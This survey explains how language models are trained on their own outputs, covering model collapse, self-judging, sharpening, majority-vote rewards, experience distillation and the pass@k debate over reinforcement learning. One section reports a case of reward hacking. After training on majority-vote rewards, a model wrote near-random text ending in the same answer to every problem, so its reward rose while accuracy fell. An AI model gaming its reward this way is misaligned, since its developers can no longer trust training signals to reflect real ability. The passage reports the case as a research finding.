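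Microsoft AI filters problems more strictly, but does so throughout the run. The model first attempts a problem 16 times. If between 5% and 80% of those attempts succeed, it then makes 128 attempts, and the problem qualifies only if between 10% and 80% of them succeed. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing both tests. Because the tests use the current model, the same problem can qualify later in the run if the model gets better at it.

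The final iteration's reinforcement learning run lasted 1,000 updates. On a held-out set of tasks from several kinds of software, the score rose from 0.734 before the run to 0.770 at update 800, then slipped to 0.762 at the end. The team chose the checkpoint from update 800 because it had the best score on this set, so 0.770 is probably a little too high. The drop at the end is small enough to be chance.

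The finished model scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. *Qwen-CUA* also plots scores across successive development checkpoints, but warns that the slope is not a controlled measure of progress. The teachers, fine-tuning data, range of software and reinforcement learning tasks all changed between iterations. An improvement could therefore come from a better teacher or new human recordings, even if the model's own attempts contributed nothing. The rise from 0.734 to 0.770 is easier to interpret, because within that run the model learned only from its own attempts and the checkers' rewards.

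## When the model is its own judge or teacher

In every iteration of Qwen-CUA, a program inspected the computer after each attempt. When no such program exists and human judgements are too expensive, developers would like the model to supply its own training signal. Whether this works depends on how well the model judges its own output and what outside information still enters the loop.

### Training on everything the model writes

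In the simplest case, each model learns from an unselected sample of the previous model's text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. The models first lose the rarest kinds of text, and later their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

Random sampling is enough to cause this, even if each model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose the first model is trained on ten sentences, six about dogs, three about cats and one about otters. It learns these proportions, then writes ten sentences, drawing each subject at random. The chance that none of them is about otters is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If that happens, the next model, which is trained on those ten sentences, can't write about otters. The chance that otters have disappeared rises to 51% after two generations.

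On average, each subject keeps its share, because a lucky draw can also produce two or three otter sentences. But a subject that disappears can't return, so the collection eventually has only one subject. The probability that it is dogs is 60%, cats 30% and otters 10%, the same as their original shares. The chance that two randomly drawn sentences have different subjects starts at 54% and falls by an average of a tenth of its value per generation, to about 19% after ten. In a larger collection of M sentences, it falls by only 1/M of its value per generation, but a subject with a probability of 1/M still has about a one-in-three chance of vanishing in the first generation.

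Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue each 64-token passage of the training set for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on these continuations. Without any of the original articles, later generations did worse, losing "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, the loss was minor. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

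The models in this experiment generated their continuations with beam search, which searches for the most probable text and so discards rare text from the start. Ordinary sampling would probably have narrowed the output more slowly.

Huang and colleagues also showed that the narrowing does not depend on rewarding common outputs. They reversed the training signal, so that every response the model sampled became less likely. Their proof predicts that entropy still falls on average, because the random errors in each update have the same effect in either direction. It predicts this even though common responses are pushed down most often, which should increase variety. In their experiment, the falls in entropy were rare but large.

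### Keeping old data and filtering new data

In their main setup, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the old data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared discarding the old data with keeping it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the new and old stories together. With the new stories alone, the error on test stories rose with each iteration, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the old stories were kept, the error stayed the same or fell.

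They also worked out the effect exactly for linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy data generated by its predecessor. Let E be the first model's expected error. If data is replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is nE. If it accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set, and its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

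E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The size of the training set explains only part of the difference. If a developer replaces the data but generates a larger set each time, the terms shrink as 1/i and the error still grows without limit:

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
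| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the old data was less effective for image models trained on faces. Their error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. In the linear case, too, keeping the old data only limits the rise in error, since no later model has a lower expected error than the first.

Improvement requires selecting good answers, and a model's own probabilities may not identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. With a tolerance of 1%, greedy decoding gave the right answer 20.2% of the time. A beam search with 50 candidates included at least one right answer 60.4% of the time, but picking the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave an accuracy of only 19.2%.

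The selection can be imperfect. Suppose that a share p of the examples have wrong labels, and that a filter keeps right ones with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. The right examples outnumber the wrong ones after filtering as long as p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a filter, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 50%. A filter that keeps 80% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones raises p* to 67%. Feng and colleagues prove that, with two possible labels and unlimited data, a simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and perfectly wrong above it. Real training doesn't change this sharply, but p* was strongly correlated with final performance in their experiments. A model trained on all of the news summaries written by a Llama 2 model did worse than the model that wrote them. Training on filtered summaries gave a better model, even when the filters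 were noisy. Llama 3 is a stronger model than Llama 2 but was worse at filtering these summaries.

Most developers who run the loop both filter the new data and keep some of the old, as the Goedel-Prover team and Polu and colleagues did. Pre-training data accumulates too, growing from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Llama 2, up to its third version, came closest to replacing old data with new. It got worse at rhyming even though a reward model had selected its training data, so filtering alone did not preserve this rare skill.

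### The gap between judging and answering

A self-training model has to supply the filter as well as the answers. Song and colleagues measure how useful that filter is by the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge accepts − accuracy of all the answers.

In the babysitting example, the gap was 6.7 percentage points. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, 40 points were left, so the relative gap is 17%. The relative gap makes it possible to compare a weak model with one that already gets nearly everything right.

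The study sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several families and had a model judge each answer once. In the most reliable method, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10. With this method, the relative gap grew steadily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The smallest models gained little or nothing from judging themselves, even when they answered a fair share of the questions correctly.

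To separate the two abilities, Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes from the Qwen2 family. These are the gaps on GSM8K school word problems, in percentage points:

| Model that answers | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B parameters | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

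No model gained more than 2.8 points by judging its own answers, whereas the smallest model gained 21.6 points with the largest judge. The gap shrinks as the answering model improves, partly because it gives fewer wrong answers and partly because those are harder to spot. A judge much weaker than the model it judges can do worse than picking answers at random.

Self-improvement also depends on the task. Most of the models could not improve on questions that require looking up facts, or on problems that exceeded their reasoning and planning abilities. A model can check a multiplication more easily than it can plan a whole solution, but it generally can't check a date it doesn't already know.

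When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. Larger models took no longer to get there. The gap probably closes because each round teaches the model to write answers it would accept, so its filter has less and less to reject. Song and colleagues also found that different judging methods accepted quite different sets of answers, so combining several improved the result.

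### Sharpening

Self-training can help even when no new information enters. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains this as sharpening, in which training shifts the model towards the responses that score highest on its own internal measure of quality. This measure is called a self-reward, such as the probability the model gives to a whole response. If the self-reward is related to correctness, the model gets better at the task, although it learns nothing it could not already have worked out.

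Suppose that a model gives answer A to a question 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that each round of training makes the new probabilities proportional to the squares of the old ones:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one round | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| After two rounds | 87% | 11% | 2% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if A is right, but falls from 30% to 11% if B is right. The procedure is the same either way because it depends only on the model's initial preferences. Overall accuracy improves if the model's favorite answer is right often enough.

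Beam search and low-temperature sampling approximate sharpening each time a model answers. Self-training does the compute-heavy search in advance and stores the result in the parameters. This is useful because the best response may be one that the model rates highly but would rarely write, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* describes as hidden knowledge. The successes of earlier self-training methods support this account, but Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue model is a counterexample when the self-reward is the model's own probability. Its most probable answers were no better than its ordinary ones, so sharpening would not have improved its answers.

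### Rewarding the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used agreement among a model's own answers as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the model on these rewards, without using the true answers.

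The researchers trained on three sets of problems and tested the model on three separate competitions. With each training set, peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. When trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past AIME competitions, the model's peak accuracy roughly equalled that of a model trained on the true answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually gave.

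The DAPO run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward suddenly rose while test accuracy fell, and the model moved far from its starting distribution. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This gets the highest possible reward because 32 identical answers always agree. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes over the data.

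Sharpening alone would have done less damage, because the model would have settled on its initial majority answer to each question, right or wrong. But the majority answer changes as the model trains, and the reward doesn't depend on whether that answer has anything to do with the question. Early in training, the model can make its answers agree more often by reasoning better, but later it may be easier to ignore the question altogether.

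Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training before the collapse. This works, but training then depends again on answers from outside the model. Only a few problems need those answers, so a developer could use this method where labeling a full training set would be too expensive.

### Filtering by repeated self-checks

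Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, instead had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to mathematics, science and programming questions. Each model wrote up to eight solutions to a question, then ran three checks on each solution: whether it fitted the question, whether its facts were right and whether it was correct overall. The model repeated each check up to five times, and only solutions that passed every time entered the training set.

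Requiring a solution to pass all 15 checks makes the filter very strict. Suppose a right solution passes each check 98% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. If the checks were independent, 74% of right solutions would survive but only 3.5% of wrong ones. However, the same model makes all the checks, so a mistake it consistently overlooks can pass all 15.

Lee and Liang report that the 4-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming, with two tests in each subject. The mathematics figure is the sum of the gains on its two tests, 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on another competition, so the average gain was about 8 points. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's gains were smaller and less consistent, as Song and colleagues' results would suggest.

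They varied parts of the pipeline to see which ones mattered:

- Eight solutions per question and five repetitions of each check gave the best mathematics scores. With few solutions per question, stricter checking could leave too little training data.
- In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it had been at the start, while training on filtered ones improved it.
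- The three kinds of check worked better than a single question about correctness repeated equally often.

The programming result conflicts with that of an earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, which improved code generation by training a model on its own raw outputs. Lee and Liang's model had already been trained extensively on reasoning, which may explain the difference, but they do not settle the question.

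The training needed no known answers, teachers or test programs. But people or other systems had supplied about 88,000 questions, and Lee and Liang chose the best checkpoint using separate benchmarks with known answers. They generated and filtered data only once for each model, so their results show that careful self-checking can help for one round, but not whether the gap would close in later rounds as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments.

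### Learning from a copy with extra information

A model can also teach itself if one copy has information that the other lacks. An agent that has failed at a task often does better the next time if its input includes a record of the failed attempt, but the improvement disappears when the record is removed. To make the improvement last, developers train a copy without the record to imitate the copy that has it.

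Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) call their method experience distillation in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. Their agent attempts the same task several times, each time with its earlier attempts in view. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, then reviews the record of these attempts. At each point, it writes the decision it would make now, knowing the outcomes. The model being trained, the student, learns to make those decisions without seeing the record. Generating this training data requires no new attempts at the task.

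| | 749 software tasks | Six text adventure games (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Starting model with the record in view | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the record itself | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| After experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

The outside information came from the tasks. In the games, the agent saw the result of each command and its score. In the software tasks, it could run tests, and Gou and colleagues kept only records that ended in an accepted solution after more than one attempt. The teacher therefore had a working solution to consult, which explains much of its 76.4%. On 494 software tasks outside the training set, the student's success rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%, so most of what it had learned was specific to the original tasks.

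On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, failed here. It transferred 9.1% of the teacher's advantage in one game and 0.4% in another, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% when the teacher wrote the decisions. Gou and colleagues suspect that the student, without the record, rarely tried the right actions. Ma and colleagues had similar difficulty with teachers that differed greatly from the student, as did Nvidia, but here the difference came only from the teacher's extra information.

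Gou and colleagues then repeated the whole process on six games. In each cycle, the agent played every game four times, learned from the record and discarded it. After five cycles and 20 plays per game, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. (In their other experiments, the untrained model averages about 15 on the same games, so this run seems to have begun from a weaker starting point.)

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, found the opposite pattern when they repeated this kind of training on other tasks. They used Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. After each attempt, the model summarized what had happened and whether it had succeeded, and the teacher received this summary. Jin and colleagues ran three cycles with their own version of experience distillation and with two related methods. In both of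 those, SDPO and OEL, the teacher scores text that the student has written. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar chores, without summaries:

| Method | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 39.6% | 39.3% | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| Experience distillation | 39.6% | 43.2% | 31.5% | 18.2% |
| SDPO | 39.6% | 44.8% | 50.5% | 44.3% |
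| OEL | 39.6% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 39.6% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Experience distillation helped in the first cycle, but the model's success rate then fell to less than half its original level. Performance also declined with the 8-billion-parameter model, though it held steady on TextCraft, a crafting game. Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved performance only slightly but did not make it collapse.

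Jin and colleagues traced part of the problem to the teacher. The updated student becomes the next cycle's teacher, but it is trained only to act without a summary, so it can lose the ability to use one. To test this, they gave every checkpoint of a partly improved version of OEL the same fixed summaries. Success with a summary fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third. By then the model did no better with a summary than without one, so as a teacher it had no advantage to pass on to the student.

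ReSAIL makes two main changes. It trains only on the steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most (the top 5% in ALFWorld), and it adds a penalty that keeps the student's behavior with a summary close to the teacher's. Choosing the steps this way raised OEL's first-cycle score from 47.1% to 61.5%, but the score fell to 37.8% by the third cycle. The penalty alone improved the score slowly, to 53.9%. Combining both changes with an adjustment that gives each attempt equal weight raised the score to 67.2%, and success with a summary rose over the cycles instead of falling. The full method took about 23% more computation than OEL.

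The two experiments with experience distillation differed in several ways:

| | Gou and colleagues, text games | Jin and colleagues, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in each cycle | 4 at each of 6 games | 1 at each of 960 tasks |
| What the teacher saw | A record of repeated attempts | A summary of one attempt |
| Outside information | Observations and game scores | Observations and success or failure |
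| Tested on | The same 6 games | 128 separate tasks |
| Result | 7.1 to 47.0 in five cycles | 39.6% to 18.2% in three cycles |

Both loops received new observations and results in every cycle, so a lack of outside information does not explain the collapse. The game scores measure how well the agent learned six particular games, where remembering a useful sequence of commands is enough. Damage to the model's general ability would show up on ALFWorld's separate tasks but might not affect the game scores. The quality of the teaching probably mattered too. Gou and colleagues had their teacher reason at length before each decision, while Jin and colleagues turned off their models' built-in thinking mode. When Gou's teacher did not reason this way, the student gained 34.9% of the teacher's advantage in one game, down from 72.5%.

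## Whether the loop adds abilities the starting model lacked

An outside check adds information about which attempts succeeded, but the attempts still come from the model. Some researchers think the loop extends the range of problems a model can solve, while others think it only raises the success rate on problems the model could already solve with enough attempts.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This evidence also matters for the slower rollout-and-distillation loop, because both methods train the model on its own successes.

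### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which another team had trained with GRPO. They also tested models trained for programming and for questions about images.

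A model that has gained new abilities should stay ahead of its starting model on pass@k even when k is large. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

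On a single problem, pass@k rises whenever pass@1 does, but averages over several problems can move in opposite directions. Suppose that training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.001. The average over the two problems is then:

| Attempts (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
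| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model succeeds more than twice as often on a single attempt. With many attempts, both models solve the first problem, so their results differ only on the second.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
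|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six algorithms, three slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the same test problems, and all six did on MATH-500. These gains over the base model are too small to show new abilities, but the results show that narrowing is not immediate or universal.

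By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k. In the loop, however, the teacher is usually an earlier generation of the same model, so distillation can add new abilities in this way only when the rollouts come from a different or larger model.

### Do lucky answers explain the result?

Right answers reached through faulty reasoning inflate pass@k. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times.

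The trained model now stayed clearly ahead of the starting model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the training data, which consisted only of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also explain how checking only the answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts contain sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time. GRPO then gives sound rollouts an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training makes sound reasoning more common, as long as it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But this argument assumes the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it doesn't show that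 training adds anything new.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the successful solutions to the hardest school problems each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model.

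The paper's standard for sound reasoning may have been lenient. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. A strict judge would reject this solution, although its method is sound. The base model's measured ability therefore depends partly on how the judge treats such errors.

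Lucky answers can't explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. But the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained on mathematics and code that kept its lead over its starting model on a newer set of programming problems.

### Does longer training help?

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied differently in *ProRL* (2025), suggesting that earlier runs had covered a single subject and had stopped before the model could really explore. They trained a model for longer on more varied tasks and found reasoning patterns that they considered new. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

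More steps alone are unlikely to be the remedy, because the model that Yue and colleagues followed lost more coverage the longer it trained. More varied tasks are a more plausible remedy. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Adding new kinds of tasks throughout a run gives the model more to learn and makes training less likely to keep reinforcing the same solutions. The two results are therefore compatible, but *ProRL* trained both longer and on more varied tasks, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

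### Why training narrows a model's attempts

Selecting successes once keeps them in proportion, but repeated reinforcement learning steps favor the successes that are already common. In the simplest case, where each complete response has its own logit, a step changes that logit in proportion to

π(y|x) · (r(x,y) − p(x)).

If one correct response has a probability of 0.04 and another 0.01, training pushes the first up four times as strongly, so its lead grows. The push is even larger at the next step because the first response is now more probable. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of successes starts with the same push, but the push weakens as the model's probabilities approach the proportions in the set.

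In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect through entropy. Reinforcing an already probable token lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. For example, if a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.33. Raising the common token's probability to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rare one's to 0.15 increases it to 0.42. During training, the tokens that earned reward were mostly ones the model already favored, so entropy fell steadily.

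Across 11 models from four families, performance R and entropy H followed the formula

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, and when entropy reaches zero it can rise no further. The implied ceiling is R = b − a.

Cui and colleagues found that after 200 steps, a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. This agrees well with the formula, which implies that a 73% fall from a starting entropy between 0.1 and 0.6 should bring 74% to 79% of the gain. The formula's constants cancel out of this calculation.

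The ceiling applies only when nobody intervenes to keep entropy up. *Recipe* (2025), a user guide for the verl training software, describes KL-Cov, a method that penalizes large changes to the tokens that lower entropy most. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks with KL-Cov, compared with 45.8% with ordinary GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only two points.

Later work casts doubt on entropy as a general guide. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that entropy collapses under GRPO but DAPO partly preserves it, so the fall depends on the algorithm. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method scored 71.0% on MATH-500 even though its entropy fell close to zero early in training. The score of a model trained with Clip-Cov, another method Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy, fell from 60.8%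 to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers ran into the length limit.

Raising the trained model's sampling temperature doesn't fully restore the lost coverage either. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the model's entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The training had therefore also made some correct solutions less likely in a way that extra randomness couldn't undo.

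### Which earlier behavior wins

Developers rarely disclose everything in a base model's training text, which makes it hard to tell where a trained model's habits come from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training models from scratch on known mixtures of text, each containing solutions to mathematics problems in recognizable formats, such as two styles of program and ordinary prose. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers.

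Within one pass over the problems, a model usually came to use one format almost exclusively, and its accuracy rose most at the same time. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model kept using some of the other formats, pass@64 held steady, and pass@1 was about the same.

Reinforcement learning usually led a model to settle on its most accurate format, even if that format was not the most common at the start. One model with 150 million parameters first wrote 62% of its solutions in one program style and 28% in another, called TinyGSM, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the first style in the pre-training data for a second model. That model settled on the first style, although its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate, and finished with a lower score than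 the original model. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model settle on a less accurate format if pre-training has favored that format strongly enough.

Billion-parameter models trained on the same mixture tended to answer in prose. Zhao and colleagues also saw improvement within a single format, and training on GSM8K raised scores on harder problems. So amplifying one behavior the starting model already had explains much of the early gain, but not all of it.

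### Gains hidden by losses

A fall in pass@k shows only that a model has lost more problems than it has gained. *RLoop* counts gains and losses separately for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each checkpoint, the model could solve some validation problems that earlier checkpoints could not, but could no longer solve others. Between distant checkpoints, the share of problems lost reached 35%. The training reward kept rising for more than 700 steps, while results on the 2024 AIME stalled or fell from around step 140.

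*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that ordinary training does produce such gains. The researchers trained the same model on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved after training.

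They blame the losses on further training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so raising that rate adds nothing to pass@256. But the extra training can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

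To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Standard GRPO would not update the model on such a group, but their version made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes lowered it.

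The final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@16. The weight is 6 for a problem with no successes in eight rollouts, about 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. BBG skips problems with four or more successes.

| Test | Base model, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
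| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

On three of the four tests, BBG mainly kept the coverage that ordinary training loses. The only clear expansion was on the 2025 AIME, by three problems out of 30. Failing 256 attempts is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

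To address these losses, RLoop goes back to the round's starting model after each round of reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes that model on successful attempts at hard problems, then starts the next round from the fine-tuned model. The attempts come from several checkpoints, so they include solutions that the final checkpoint no longer produces.

| Test, pass@32 | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLoop |
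|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 29.6% | 32.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.2% | 30.0% | 37.0% |
| MATH | 76.0% | 70.2% | 80.0% |

Average accuracy on a single attempt also rose, from 31.5% with ordinary training to 34.4%. The method thus produced further gains from the same model and training problems after the ordinary run had peaked. The evidence that it added abilities the base model lacked is weaker. On Minerva and Omni-MATH, its lead over the base model at k = 32 is only about one point, and the base model might overtake it with more attempts.

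Answer formats also complicate the comparison. In the RLoop experiments, the starting model averaged 24.7% on MATH, but Chen and colleagues measured 64.5% for the same model on MATH-500, counting a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right. The tests and settings differ, but some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from learning to present answers in the expected format.

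Other work supports the view that the loop mostly redistributes existing ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the fall in pass@k to problems that the base model solved only occasionally. It proposes a way to keep those problems solvable, but concludes that making new ones solvable requires something else, such as distillation, search or a curriculum. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. This loss is avoidable at least on the benchmark averages that Chen and colleagues report, where BBG improved pass@k at every measured k on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of outputs but not how the models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning.

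### How reliable steps open up new tasks

Even if training only makes existing skills more reliable, it can enable the model to complete tasks it almost always failed before. When a task needs several steps, its success rate is roughly the product of the steps' success rates. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes the task 0.24% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 70% raises that of the task to 17%.

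Researchers tested this on four artificial systems of calculation that the models were unlikely to have seen before. In one, the letters A to Z stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model adds two three-letter strings letter by letter, returning to A after Z. For example, ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

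After training, models reached a success rate of at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the tasks they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. Their success rate on these tasks averaged about 60%. The models may not have started from zero, because a task with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%. But a rise from 2% or less to 60% makes a large practical difference. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

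The same arithmetic can turn a nearly hopeless task into useful training data. Take a task with ten steps, and assume that the steps succeed independently:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task | Chance of at least one success in 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | about 1 in 165 | 18% |
| 0.8 | about 1 in 9 | 97% |

At first, the developer would need about 6,600 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. If training on easier tasks raises the success rate of each step to 0.6, nearly one in five of the harder tasks supplies an example in the next round. Training on those examples can improve the steps further, and at 0.8 almost every task supplies one. Each round only has to reinforce what the model already does some of the time, and after a few rounds the model solves tasks that it would almost never have solved at the start.

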